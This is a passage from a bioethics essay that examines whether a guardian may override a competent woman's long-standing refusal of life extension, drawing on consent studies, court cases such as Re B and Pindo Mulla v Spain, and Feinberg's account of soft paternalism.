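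B has a weaker case for having his refusal honoured than C, a prisoner whose team knows from earlier emergencies that he has capacity and that his wish persists. The moderate view therefore supports emergency intervention in most cases, mainly because the team does not know these things about the patient. Mara's guardian does not have that reason, since he does not have to decide within minutes and has had ten years to learn what she wants and whether she is competent.

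It is less clear whether Mara meets the condition about unbearable circumstances, since she is healthy. Tarasenko-Struc judges a patient's reasons by what she stably cares about, so a life she could no longer find meaningful might qualify. Because he offers the four conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, failing one would not show that she lacks the right. But his third condition does not fit easily with the right he is defending. If a patient claims that nobody may enter her body without her consent, it is unclear why that claim should depend on how reasonable her wish is. He suggests that clinicians may take a refusal that fails even a minimal standard of reasonableness as evidence that the patient lacks capacity. That would explain why they should look more closely at such a refusal, but not why they could override it after finding that she has capacity.

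The argument also covers only some of the ways a guardian could keep Mara alive. If she needs regular infusions to stop her from aging, each forced infusion invades her body. But if medicine has halted her aging for good, the guardian might never need to touch her. He could lock her door and have someone watch her. Tarasenko-Struc notes that holding a patient down can violate her bodily autonomy, her right to decide what she does with her body, without invading her body. He believes that invasions are worse, other things being equal. But other things are not equal between one injection and centuries of confinement, and it would be strange if the guardian could avoid the objection by choosing confinement. The appeal to sovereignty handles confinement better, because the daughter who keeps the salt never touches her father either.

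### When a capable person decides badly

The guardian could argue instead that Mara's refusal does not count because she has not thought about it well enough. Many philosophers and bioethicists hold that consent must be autonomous to be valid. This can mean that a person must be able to decide rationally and by her own values, or that she must actually do so. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested which of these ordinary people require. In three preregistered studies, paid online participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk read stories in which someone says yes. Depending on the version, the person thinks carefully, could think carefully but doesn't, or is unable to. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person had really consented.

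| Mean rating of consent | Able, and decides carefully | Able, but decides carelessly | Unable to decide carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Study 2 (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Study 3 (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

The stories in the first study concerned ankle surgery, sex after a date and a police search of a home. Participants thought the careless person was less likely to have made the right choice, but they did not think the consent was less valid. The second study used a harder test, in which a man called Marvin agrees to the surgery on impulse, under peer pressure, without informing himself or out of superstition, and the story states that surgery is the wrong choice for him. His carelessness still made no significant difference to the ratings, although the statistical evidence that it had no effect was weak.

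In the third study, a hospital patient called Jessica lets a man sell her precious bracelet to an innocent buyer. When Jessica had decided carefully, 81% of participants thought the buyer was now the rightful owner, compared with 57% when she had been careless and 21% when medication had left her unable to decide. Carelessness did lower ratings of consent in this study, but participants also doubted that the careless Jessica was as capable as she was described as being, which may explain the result. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers had to exclude about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing comprehension checks, so this study deserves less weight than the other two.

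Information may matter more than careful thought. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports an experiment about donating frozen eggs to research, in which mean ratings of valid consent rose from 4.87 when the donor received no information to 5.79 with broad information and 6.49 with specific information. This doesn't help the guardian much, because Mara is well informed.

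A more serious limitation is that all these experiments are about people who say yes. On Sun's view, consent should be harder to give than to withdraw, so if a capable person's careless yes to surgery is valid, her careless no should be too. But people may not apply this reasoning consistently to mental illness. In a Norwegian survey, *Public attitudes and health law in conflict*, 71% of respondents agreed that a competent patient should have the right to refuse treatment for a heart attack, but only 55% agreed when the illness was psychosis. Both patients were described as competent, so some respondents either doubted this or thought competence was not enough.

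Opinion surveys cannot establish what anyone owes to Mara, but Demaree-Cotton (2020), in *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, draws an ethical conclusion from the early results. She suggests that doctors should encourage patients to decide well, but must respect what capable patients decide even when they decide irrationally or inauthentically. The guardian could reject this and demand good reasoning as well as capacity. He would then have to show that Mara had reasoned badly, and her wish to die would not be enough to show it. Even if he succeeded, he would have shown only that her refusal was defective, and he would still not have her consent. *Contentment is not consent* makes a similar point about disabled people whose carers infer that they are content with where they are kept. It argues that an inferred contentment is not an act and so changes nobody's duties.

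### Does death destroy what the refusal protects?

The strongest argument for overriding Mara's refusal rests on the value of having the last say, not on hypothetical consent. If Mara dies, she exercises her sovereignty once and loses centuries of further decisions about where to live, whom to love and what to work on, all of which she would keep if her guardian overrode her on this one matter. So someone who cares about her sovereignty, and not just her welfare, seems to have a reason to keep her alive. The argument resembles the common view that respecting people's freedom does not require letting them sign themselves into slavery.

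The argument is persuasive if sovereignty is something to maximize. But *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* draws on Joel Feinberg's observation that "autonomy" can mean several things, including the capacity to govern oneself, the exercise of that capacity, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Death ends the capacity and its exercise, but it does not follow that others respect the right by overriding it now so that its holder can keep it. Similarly, we would not respect a woman's right to refuse sex by violating it once to protect her from two later violations. Enoch does not decide whether autonomy is a good or a constraint on what others may do. To make his case, the guardian would have to argue that it is a good he may promote at Mara's expense.

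He would also have to apply his reasoning to other patients. A competent patient who refuses a life-saving transfusion on religious grounds gives up every later decision, as does one who declines another round of chemotherapy that would have worked. If the loss of future choices justified overriding Mara, it would justify overriding them too, and no capable adult would have the right to refuse treatment she needed to survive.

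The comparison with slavery is weaker than it looks, because Mara's guardian overrides her present refusal. A court that won't enforce a slavery contract respects the person's present refusal by letting her leave, whatever she agreed to before.

Even if sovereignty is a good to be promoted, it is doubtful that keeping Mara alive promotes it. She refuses again every year, and every year her guardian overrides her on the question that matters most to her, though he describes this as a single interference. The decisions he leaves her are all about how to spend a life she does not want. The argument that keeping someone alive promotes her sovereignty is much stronger for a person in a crisis. If others keep her safe for a few weeks and then return the decision to her, she loses her say only for a short time, whereas wrongly letting her die would be permanent. Mara's guardian could use this argument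 only if he were willing to set a date on which he would accept her answer.

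## How the law treats refusals and imagined choices

A hospital unsure whether it may treat a patient against her will can ask a judge. Judges' rulings are a practical test of premise 3, the claim that what Mara would agree to outweighs what she says. Courts rely on imagined choices mainly when a patient cannot make a valid decision. When she can, they generally accept her refusal without asking what she would say after further reflection.

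### Karen Quinlan's lucid interval

Substituted judgment means deciding for an incapacitated person by asking what she would have chosen. A famous early example is *In re Quinlan*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1976. Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 22, was in a vegetative state and on a respirator, and her doctors declined to withdraw it. Her father, Joseph, asked to become her guardian, with authority to end the treatment.

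The court imagined Karen becoming "miraculously lucid for an interval" and understanding that she would soon return to the same hopeless condition. It had no doubt that she could then choose to stop life support, even if she would die. Since she could not choose, the court allowed her guardian and family to give their best judgment of whether she would have chosen to stop it. Before anyone withdrew the respirator, her doctors and a hospital ethics committee also had to agree that she had no reasonable possibility of recovering consciousness.

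The imagined Karen is awake and knows her prognosis, but she has the same values as the real Karen and is no wiser. She resembles Dworkin's bleeding man, who would need only to be awake to consent.

The evidence of what Karen would have chosen was weaker. Friends remembered relevant conversations with her, but the court gave their testimony little weight. It trusted her family's judgment instead, adding that the overwhelming majority of people in her situation would choose the same way. The majority's preference is some evidence of what Karen would have wanted, but it is a poor guide to what someone with unusual values would want.

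Part of the court's reasoning could help Mara's guardian. The court held that the state's interest in preserving life weakens, and the patient's right grows, as treatment becomes more invasive and the prognosis gets worse. It contrasted Karen with Delores Heston, a severely injured young woman in an earlier New Jersey case who needed surgery and a blood transfusion and could expect a long and healthy life with them. Mara's prognosis is much more like Heston's than Karen's. But the court also noted that Heston was in such extreme shock that she could not express an informed choice, whereas Mara has expressed hers for ten years.

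### Who bears the risk of a mistake

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered how much evidence of a patient's wishes a state may demand. Nancy Cruzan was severely injured in a car accident and had almost no chance of recovering her mental faculties. Her parents asked to end her artificial feeding and hydration. Missouri's highest court refused because it found no clear and convincing evidence that Nancy would have wanted this.

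The Supreme Court assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse such treatment, but it held that Missouri could insist on this standard of proof for a patient who could no longer speak for herself. The standard placed more of the risk of a mistake on the people who wanted to stop treatment. Missouri could do this because a mistaken decision to continue treatment might later be corrected, while a wrongful death could not. The state could also follow only Nancy's own wishes and not leave the decision to her family, however loving they were.

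In both American cases, the family appealed to an imagined choice to let a patient die. Mara's guardian uses the same kind of appeal to keep her alive. He might borrow the argument that, when in doubt, he should choose the error he can correct, but his doubt is different from Missouri's. Missouri was unsure what Nancy wanted because she could not say. Mara's guardian knows what she wants but is unsure whether she would want something else under other conditions. If he had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that she would choose life, his evidence would have to outweigh everything she has said for a decade.

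### The patient who had not tried rehabilitation

The High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), usually known as *Re B*, concerned a woman who could speak for herself. Ms B was 43 and had worked as a senior manager in social work. A haemorrhage in her neck had paralysed her from the neck down, and she depended on a ventilator. In spring 2001 she asked her hospital to stop the ventilation. Two psychiatrists there concluded that she had capacity and then changed their assessments. In August an independent psychiatrist found that she had capacity, and the hospital accepted his view but still did not stop the ventilation. One of her doctors said she felt she was being asked to kill Ms B.

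The hospital's best argument came from a surgeon specialising in spinal injuries. He agreed that Ms B was mentally competent but thought she could not give informed consent, because she had never experienced a rehabilitation unit or life in the community with modern equipment. He believed that gaining this experience might take two years. He had known patients who, soon after their injuries, wanted to die but later changed their minds, though he accepted that none he had studied had gone home still dependent on a ventilator.

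This is close to the claim that Ms B would agree if she reflected, but it appeals to experience instead of reflection. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, thought trying rehabilitation was probably excellent advice for most patients in Ms B's position, but she rejected the idea that a patient must try it to have capacity. People often have to make medical decisions without first experiencing the results. If Ms B had to try rehabilitation before she could validly refuse it, she would have no right to choose whether to go.

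Mara's guardian would face the same difficulty if he told her that she cannot judge the next century until she has lived it. He could repeat this at the end of every century, so her refusal would never count.

The hospital also argued that Ms B was ambivalent, because she had said she was relieved when doctors called off an earlier plan to stop the ventilator. She told the court that she had been relieved not to have to say goodbye to her friends and family yet, and that she had never changed her mind. Butler-Sloss accepted this and held that ambivalence matters only if it genuinely strikes at the root of a patient's capacity. So a few remarks from Mara about things she still enjoys would not be enough to set aside her decision.

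The High Court found that the hospital trust had been treating Ms B unlawfully since August 2001 and awarded her a small sum in damages. Doctors who felt unable to carry out her wishes had a duty to find others who would. The judge, Butler-Sloss, warned against a "benevolent paternalism" that fails to recognise the autonomy of severely disabled patients. She hoped that Ms B would choose to live, and told her that her past decision did not bind her and that she would have a lot to offer if she reconsidered, but she left the decision with Ms B.

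### Weighing a fact and giving it no weight

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 later put the test of capacity for England and Wales into statute. Courts must presume that an adult has capacity. She lacks it only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity.

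The Court of Protection's *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015) shows how much can depend on "use or weigh". C needed dialysis after a suicide attempt damaged her kidneys. Her doctors thought she would probably recover, although some had told her the outcome was uncertain. She accepted dialysis for several weeks and then refused to continue. She found it painful and exhausting, and feared she would need it for life. She also did not want to grow old or live without the glamour she had valued. Her family supported her right to refuse.

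Two psychiatrists concluded that C could not use or weigh the information about her prognosis. One pointed to her rigid belief that she would never recover, the other to her inability to imagine different futures or to consider how her death would affect her daughters. Both attributed this to a personality disorder, one only tentatively. A third psychiatrist thought she had capacity, but his report had serious weaknesses, and the judge, Mr Justice MacDonald, relied on it mainly for its record of what C had said.

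MacDonald decided that the hospital had not proved that C lacked capacity. He found that she had sometimes dismissed her prognosis outright, but at other times had acknowledged that she could recover and said that she still did not want to. Considering a fact and giving it no weight is different from being unable to consider it. He also worried that one psychiatrist had set the test too high by looking for a balanced and nuanced conclusion. Since C had capacity, the court had no power to override her, and he dismissed the application.

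Under English law, Mara's guardian would have to show that she was unable to use or weigh the information, which is much harder to prove than that she had not reflected enough. Mara could know that she might come to love music in fifty years and decide that this did not matter enough. The guardian could call that a mistake, but he could not cite it as proof that she was incapable of deciding.

The case also gives some support to his worry that a finding of capacity can be wrong. MacDonald called the evidence finely balanced, and he disagreed with two experienced psychiatrists. The hospital had to prove that C lacked capacity, and she might have lost if the burden of proof had been hers.

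If she had lost, the court would have decided what was in her best interests. Under the Act, anyone making such a decision must consider the person's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence them if they had capacity. English law therefore uses imagined choices when people cannot decide for themselves, but only as one consideration among several.

### Can someone refuse for no reason?

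English judges have repeatedly said that a capable adult may refuse treatment for rational reasons, irrational reasons or no reason at all. In practice, a patient who wants to refuse life-saving treatment may have to explain herself at length. Ms B gave evidence from her hospital bed for about an hour and a half. *Comment on Re B (Adult)*, in a symposium on the case, points out that questioning her reasons in such detail, apparently as a precondition for finding her competent, seems to contradict the rule that a patient needs no reason to refuse.

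Courts can defend some of this questioning. Lord Donaldson held in *Re T* (1992) that a more serious decision requires greater capacity, and asking a patient about her reasons is one way to find out whether she understands what will happen. Butler-Sloss warned doctors not to confuse a difference in values with a lack of competence. But people are most likely to question a patient's competence when her values seem strangest. Philosophers also disagree about whether any capacity test can avoid judging the decision itself.

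### When the refusal came earlier

Ms B and C could both explain their refusals, but a patient in an emergency may be unable to repeat or explain a refusal she made earlier. *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024) concerned a Jehovah's Witness who had recorded in an advance directive and a lasting power of attorney that she refused blood transfusions even if her life was in danger. In 2018 she had serious internal bleeding, and her local hospital sent her by ambulance to another in Madrid. Before she arrived, doctors there faxed a judge for guidance, wrongly stating that she refused all types of treatment and omitting her name. The judge authorised whatever treatment was needed to save her, and doctors gave her blood during surgery.

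Spain's government argued that nobody could simply presume the woman would have maintained her refusal once death was close. This was a reasonable worry, because patients do sometimes change their minds at that point. But the argument also relied on an imagined change of mind, and the judge had given her no chance to confirm her decision.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, accepted that a competent adult may refuse treatment even when refusing it will be fatal, but held that states must have safeguards to ensure that the refusal is genuine. The patient must have decided freely, with legal capacity and an understanding of the consequences. Her refusal must be clear, specific and unambiguous, apply to the present situation and represent her current position. If doctors in an emergency have reasonable grounds to doubt any of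 this, they must make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt. If they still cannot establish that she meant to refuse life-saving treatment, their duty to protect her life prevails.

Spain had not followed an adequate process. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the judge had lacked essential information about the patient's written wishes, and neither the patient nor anyone connected with her learned of the decision in time to correct this. Later proceedings did not properly examine the omission or whether she had been able to decide for herself. The Council of Europe's *ECHR Grand Chamber ruling against Spain* reports that the court unanimously found a violation of her right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion, and awarded her 12,000 euros.

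The ruling allows doctors to act on honest doubt when time is short, but Mara's guardian is not under that pressure. The ruling is also not a direct precedent for Mara's case, because the court stressed that the applicant wanted to recover and distinguished her from people who wish to end their lives.

### Germany's right to a self-determined death

In February 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a 2015 criminal law against organised or repeated assistance with suicide. The court held that the constitutional right of personality includes a right to a self-determined death, which covers the freedom to seek help from others and to use it if they offer it. The right is not limited to people who are seriously or incurably ill, and the state may not reject someone's reasons because they conflict with common values or ideas of what is rational.

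The court also held that the state has a duty to protect people from decisions that are not really their own. For a decision to be free, the person must be able to form her will without the influence of an acute mental disorder. She must know the relevant facts, including the alternatives, and be free from undue pressure. Her decision must also be lasting and firm. The state may require counselling and waiting periods and check that organisations offering help are reliable. Although nobody has a duty to assist, the state may not use these safeguards to make the right impossible to exercise in practice.

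These checks allow for reflection, since a person who has to wait and discuss her decision may change her mind. But at the end of the process, her actual decision counts. If Mara's guardian accepted similar limits, he could ask her to speak to a counsellor and wait some months, but he could not keep restarting the process until she agreed with him.

The court left the German parliament free to regulate assisted suicide. In July 2023 the Bundestag rejected two competing bills. One would have restored a criminal ban, with an exception for people who had gone through psychiatric assessment, counselling and a waiting period. The other would have relied mainly on counselling.

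### Refusing treatment and getting help to die

Most courts distinguish much more sharply than the German court did between leaving a person untreated and helping her die. *Re B* cites Lord Goff's statement in an earlier case that a patient who declines life-prolonging treatment does not commit suicide, and that a doctor who complies does not assist a suicide. *In Re Quinlan* separates inflicting deadly harm on oneself from declining artificial life support. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002) that the right to life does not include a right to die, and that Britain's ban on assisting suicide did not violate the applicant's right to private life.

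C's case shows that this distinction does not depend only on what the patient hopes will happen. MacDonald listed C's original aim of ending her life among her reasons for refusing dialysis, but still held that she could refuse it. Her right to refuse protected her from forced treatment, which would have meant repeated heavy sedation, but it did not entitle her to make anyone help her die.

The right to refuse does not stop doctors from helping in most emergencies after a suicide attempt. Confusion, shock, pain or drugs can temporarily remove a patient's capacity, and under the guidance in *Re B* doctors must care for her in her best interests while they find out whether she has it. The Mental Health Act 1983 also allows doctors in England and Wales to give a detained patient many treatments for a mental disorder without her consent, even if she has capacity. Courts have interpreted this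 to include treating the physical effects of self-harm. In *Pindo Mulla*, the European court expressly distinguished cases about people in detention, including those detained for mental-health reasons.

Mara's legal position therefore depends partly on whether her guardian keeps her alive by treatment or by confinement. *Re B* suggests that in England she could refuse further infusions without first going to court, because the law presumes that she has capacity and doctors must respect a capable patient's refusal. To confine her, her guardian would need legal authority, and under mental-health law he would have to show that she had a mental disorder serious enough to justify confinement. Her doctors have found no treatable depression, and he could not prove a disorder simply by saying that she would want to live if she were well.

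## Soft paternalism: is the wish to die a voluntary choice?

Mara's guardian can avoid weighing her refusal against an imagined agreement by turning to soft paternalism and questioning whether the refusal is voluntary. If her wish to die were not voluntary, overriding it would not take away her final say, because she would not yet have had it.

### The unsafe bridge

Enoch's example of a bystander holding a man back has a predecessor in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill imagines someone starting to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill says that an official, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

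Mill then narrows the permission. If an accident is possible but not certain, nobody else can judge whether the man's reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him and let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

Later writers discuss a walker who wants to fall, a case Mill does not consider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, a soft paternalist who could not warn the walker would hold him to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and wants to end his life, the soft paternalist must let him cross, while a hard paternalist may go on holding him.

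This follows from Mill's reason for seizing the man, but a walker who knows that the bridge will collapse may still not be choosing voluntarily. He could be delirious or acting under a threat.

### Voluntary enough

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, explains what else affects whether a choice is voluntary. He is writing about what the state may make a crime, but his account is useful for private interveners too. As Arneson summarises it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person makes it under coercion, is mistaken about a relevant fact, is in an emotional state that prevents clear thinking, reasons badly, or gives the matter too little thought. A fully voluntary choice is supposed to express the person's stable values faithfully.

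Feinberg doubts that any real choice meets all these conditions, and thinks some of them are often irrelevant. A woman can voluntarily stop helping a friend who has wronged her even though she is angry. A headache may cloud someone's judgement about a contract, but it hardly invalidates his decision to take an aspirin.

Feinberg therefore asks whether a choice is voluntary enough, and his threshold depends on what is at stake. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a bystander may tell him but has no right to grab his arm. If the man is about to season his eggs with poison, mistaking it for salt, the bystander must step in.

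By Feinberg's rules of thumb, a choice must be more voluntary when the harm is graver, more probable, or irreversible. A bystander who wrongly decides that a fatal choice was voluntary can never correct the mistake, so if he knows only that someone has chosen to die, he must apply a strict standard. But Feinberg thinks that death may do little harm to an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness, so her choice to die could count as voluntary by a lower standard than a depressed young person would have to meet. There is still a limit to how low the standard can go, because all deaths are equally final.

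He does not allow an intervener to raise the threshold just because the intervener thinks a person's goal is not worth the risk, since that would replace her view of what is worthwhile with the intervener's. But the rule about grave harm makes this hard to avoid, because someone has to judge how much harm the death would do. Mara's guardian would say that death would deprive a healthy woman of centuries of life, while Mara would say that she would lose almost nothing she wants. If the guardian sets the standard by his own estimate, his values influence the result before he asks her anything. He would do better to rely on the irreversibility of death, which Mara also accepts. That would justify a strict test for her, but no stricter than for anyone else who chooses to die.

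### Why a crisis justifies a pause

Suppose a stranger finds a woman in a sudden crisis who is refusing help. He cannot tell whether she is intoxicated, in shock, acutely ill or acting on a false belief. He can justify intervening because he has a real doubt about whether she is choosing voluntarily, and he can resolve it only by keeping her safe. This is a strong case for emergency suicide prevention, and it does not require him to know her deepest values or to claim that an idealized self would choose life after reflection.

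Feinberg does sometimes describe the intervener's assumption in hypothetical terms. He writes that when we stop someone like the man at the bridge, we think his present choice is not the one he "would make if given the chance". Unlike Mara's guardian, the intervener then gives him that chance. Once the man has heard about the bridge, he speaks for himself and can correct the assumption if it was wrong.

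Feinberg also does not assume that most people who want to die have chosen involuntarily, because he thinks their motives vary so much that the intention alone is probably no evidence either way. He bases the case for intervening on how grave and final the harm is. He may be too cautious about drawing inferences from the intention. Studies that reconstruct the lives of people who died by suicide have generally found that most had a mental illness. That does not show that their choices were involuntary, but it gives a stranger more reason to doubt that they were voluntary.

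A reason of this kind also limits how long the stranger may intervene. If an inquiry shows that the woman's choice is voluntary, he is no longer justified in holding her. If it shows that she is impaired, others may keep her safe and treat her for as long as the impairment lasts, which could be a few hours or, for some people, the rest of their lives. Soft paternalism's limit therefore applies only to holding someone because of a doubt, and it requires the people holding her to try to settle that doubt.

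Feinberg imagines an official tribunal that would look for evidence that the choice was the person's own, without asking whether it was wise. He thinks making a man prove that he was calm, competent and free would be a "dubious compliment" to his autonomy. The man could still help his case by giving a reason for his choice, and even a bad reason would help if it made the choice easier to understand.

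### How the limit can disappear

The limit depends on someone eventually resolving the doubt, which may never happen, for several reasons. One is that the person keeps rejecting what others tell her. Feinberg imagines a walker who reads a sign warning that a bridge is unsafe, calls the warning a lie, and starts to cross. Arneson had argued earlier that a plainly visible sign would remove any ground for stopping him. Feinberg replies that the man may be stubborn and unreasonable, but he still has not chosen to fall. This seems to justify stopping him that day, but if he never believes the sign, Feinberg's reply would allow others to keep him off the bridge permanently.

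Mara's guardian could try to use this by saying that she would enjoy the next century and stubbornly refuses to believe it. But Feinberg's reply works only if the intervener knows that he is right. Feinberg imagines a distinguished biochemist whose own experiments lead him to disagree with a government laboratory about whether a drug is harmful. Since nobody knows for certain, the biochemist may take the drug, even though he might be wrong. Nobody knows for certain what Mara would enjoy in a hundred years either. The guardian might say instead that she has misjudged what matters most to her. Feinberg thinks that if such a mistake comes only from her difficulty in making up her mind, it is her own responsibility and her choice is still voluntary.

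A second way is for the inquiry to keep restarting. A stranger who finds the same woman in a crisis a year later may reasonably stop her again, because he does not know what anyone learned about her before, and even if he did, her state of mind might have changed. This reasoning can justify several short interventions by people with new grounds for doubt, but not one long intervention by someone who has had the answer for years.

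The guardian can also cause the doubt himself. Feinberg accepts a complete ban on helping prisoners to die, even though some may truly want to, because prisons are so coercive that officials could hardly rule out manipulation or intimidation. If Mara's guardian has locked her up, he could likewise say he cannot trust a wish formed in confinement. He would then be confining her because of a doubt he had caused. If he worries that confinement has distorted her judgement, he should end it, with whatever temporary protection she needs, and ask her again.

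### A stricter test for refusing than for accepting

Feinberg's rules of thumb have a counterpart in medicine, the "sliding-scale" test of capacity. The more dangerous a patient's decision, the more clearly she has to show that she can understand and weigh it. A patient who accepts a safe, life-saving operation does not have to show much, but if she refuses it, her doctors may question her at length. Lord Donaldson took a similar view in *Re T*.

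The same patient, on the same afternoon and with the same information, can then have the capacity to say yes but not to say no. This looks odd if capacity is an ability, since her mind does not get weaker when she changes her answer. Critics can also object that the doctors test her properly only when she disagrees with them, which in practice favours whatever they recommended. That would be hard paternalism under another name. It would also reverse Sun's view that consent should be hard to give and easy to withdraw.

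The best defence appeals to the harm that mistakes can do. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, describes how a theory of autonomy can set standards so demanding that people lose authority over decisions others ought to respect, or so lax that harmful decisions carry authority even though they are not autonomous. Wrongly judging a patient capable does little harm when she accepts a treatment that will save her, but it can kill her when she refuses it.

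This makes most sense if the scale sets how much evidence of ability doctors need, not how much ability the patient needs. A pharmacist may check a prescription for a dangerous drug twice, but the correct dose does not depend on how often she checks it. Doctors could likewise require the same ability whether the patient says yes or no, and look harder for it when the answer could be fatal. Feinberg goes further and raises the required degree of voluntariness itself, so he is more open to the charge that he makes it harder for people to choose what others think is bad for them.

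Some invented numbers illustrate the limits of the appeal to mistakes. Suppose it is 99 times worse to let an impaired woman die than to hold a woman for a week when her choice was voluntary. If a week is enough to find out whether she is impaired, holding her is the better bet whenever the chance of impairment is above 1%. Now suppose the choice is between letting her die and holding her for centuries, and that wrongly holding her for so long is half as bad as wrongly letting her die. Holding her is then the better bet only if the chance is above one in three. Someone who thinks rights should not be weighed against harms in this way will consider the calculation incomplete. But even someone who accepts it needs far more evidence to hold Mara indefinitely than to hold a stranger for a week.

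Feinberg defends the asymmetry with a real case from a doctor, Robert Bastron. A 59-year-old farmer with a broken neck had been on and off a ventilator for six months. While calm, he asked his doctors not to use it again. When his breathing next failed, the lack of oxygen left him agitated and disoriented, and he asked for the ventilator. His sons wanted the doctors to follow his earlier decision. Feinberg thinks the doctors should have given him the ventilator, because if that was a mistake, they could withhold it the next time his breathing failed, but they could not reverse his death.

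But Feinberg thinks this reasoning stops holding if the cycle repeats often enough. He considers a 1976 California law excessive because it let patients revoke an instruction to withhold treatment whatever their mental state. He imagines that the farmer recovers repeatedly, is dismayed each time to find that doctors overruled his calm decision, and finally asks them to ignore his next panicked request. If qualified witnesses are satisfied that the farmer understands the pattern, Feinberg would respect his settled preference. So even someone who favours caution can eventually have enough evidence of what a person wants. Mara's case is easier in one respect, because she has never asked to be kept alive.

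### "She wants to die, so she cannot decide"

An intervener can make any test impossible to pass by treating the wish to die as proof that the person has failed it. Feinberg finds four versions of this move in Brian Clark's play *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*, first shown on television in 1972. Ken Harrison, a young sculptor, is paralysed from the neck down after a car accident. After six months he asks to leave hospital, knowing that he will die without its care. His situation resembles that of Ms B, who could refuse her ventilator under English law.

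Harrison's doctor, Emerson, says that Harrison is suicidal, and takes this to show that depression has impaired his judgement. He adds that a man with such a quick mind would never calmly choose suicide, so Harrison must be unbalanced. A psychiatrist warns Harrison that his intelligence weakens his case, because it gives him resources for living that other people lack. A more sympathetic doctor notices that Harrison is enjoying the legal fight, which suggests that he may not want to die. Harrison has been invited to make his case, but whatever he says in support of it counts against him. Feinberg compares these arguments to the rule in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22* that a pilot can be excused from combat if he is crazy, but asking to be excused shows that he is sane.

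White, in *Refusal of Treatment, Suicide Intervention and Autonomy*, describes the same circular reasoning in medicine. Doctors infer that a patient is depressed because she wants to die, and that she is incompetent because she is depressed, so intervention is always appropriate. White then imagines that medicine could greatly extend human life. A doctor could treat a refusal of life extension as a symptom, carry out the procedure anyway, and promise to discuss it when the patient felt better. But the patient would count as better only once she stopped wanting to die and agreed to the procedure, so Mara's guardian could use this reasoning to keep her alive for ever.

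White accepts brief intervention in some cases, such as when someone has taken a strong hallucinogenic drug. She objects to prolonged intervention by people whose only evidence of incompetence is the wish to die. She claims this happens in many cases but does not show how many. Her argument also does not apply to a doctor who finds other signs of severe depression.

The view that the wish to die is strong evidence of impairment also has a non-circular version. White quotes the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who points out that many people who kill themselves also want to live, and that many have a temporary and treatable depression. The sociologist David Greenberg argued that most people who attempt suicide do not wholeheartedly want to die. Tarasenko-Struc similarly suggests that clinicians may treat a wholly unreasonable refusal as a sign of incapacity. These writers can say that impairments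 often cause the wish to die, just as infections often cause fevers, without claiming that the wish is itself an impairment. They can also say that a doctor who sees the wish should look for an impairment.

Once a doctor has examined the patient, how strongly her wish to die still suggests impairment depends on how accurate the examination is. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people who express the wish are impaired, and that an examination detects 95% of them and never identifies an unimpaired person as impaired. It will clear 145 people, of whom 45, almost a third, are impaired. That supports a second examination and perhaps a waiting period. If the second examination is just as accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, only about two impaired people will remain among the 102 or so it clears. These figures are invented, and real examinations may miss the same people, so it matters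 that different people examine the patient in different ways. But an examination tests for impairment only if some possible result would reduce the doubt.

A harder problem is that an illness might leave someone's reasoning intact but change what she cares about or how the future looks to her. Pugh cites an English judge who found that a woman with anorexia could not weigh the advantages of eating because her need not to gain weight overpowered every other thought. A wish to die might overpower other thoughts in the same way. The judge's finding explains how the illness prevented the woman from weighing anything else, so it is not circular. Anyone seeking to override a person's wish to die would need to show something comparable. The strength of the wish would not be enough, since people also hold firmly to decisions they have thought through.

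Feinberg examines how a depressed person reasons, without regard to what he is asking for. He asks whether the person is fully aware of his situation, thinks coherently and consistently, and can tell what is relevant. Severe depression can distort someone's judgement, or distract him from a complicated decision he does not care about, but it need not do either. Harrison's misery is an understandable response to his injuries, and it makes him concentrate on the decision. Feinberg is persuasive about Harrison, though it helps that Clark wrote him as exceptionally lucid. Feinberg's questions would be less reliable for someone whose illness had changed her values but not her ability to reason. In her case, it would be more useful to know what she cared about before she fell ill, and whether treatment changes her mind.

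### Checking Mara's choice

If Mara's guardian wants to find out whether her choice is voluntary, he can check at least four things.

- **Information.** He can ask her to explain in her own words what she would be giving up, what medicine can offer her, and how other people have found life at her age. If she has a fact wrong, he should correct it and ask her again.
- **Mood.** Doctors can look for depression and other illnesses, using Feinberg's questions about her reasoning and comparing her present values with her earlier ones. They have found no treatable depression. If the guardian suspects one that nobody can treat, he has to show that it exists and that it distorts her judgement.
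- **Pressure.** Someone independent can talk to her alone and ask who would gain from her death, whether anyone has made her feel like a burden, and whether she wants to die or only to get away from her guardian.
- **Stability.** Different people can ask her at different times and in different moods. Ten years of the same answer is strong evidence here, although it would not reveal an illness that had lasted for all ten.

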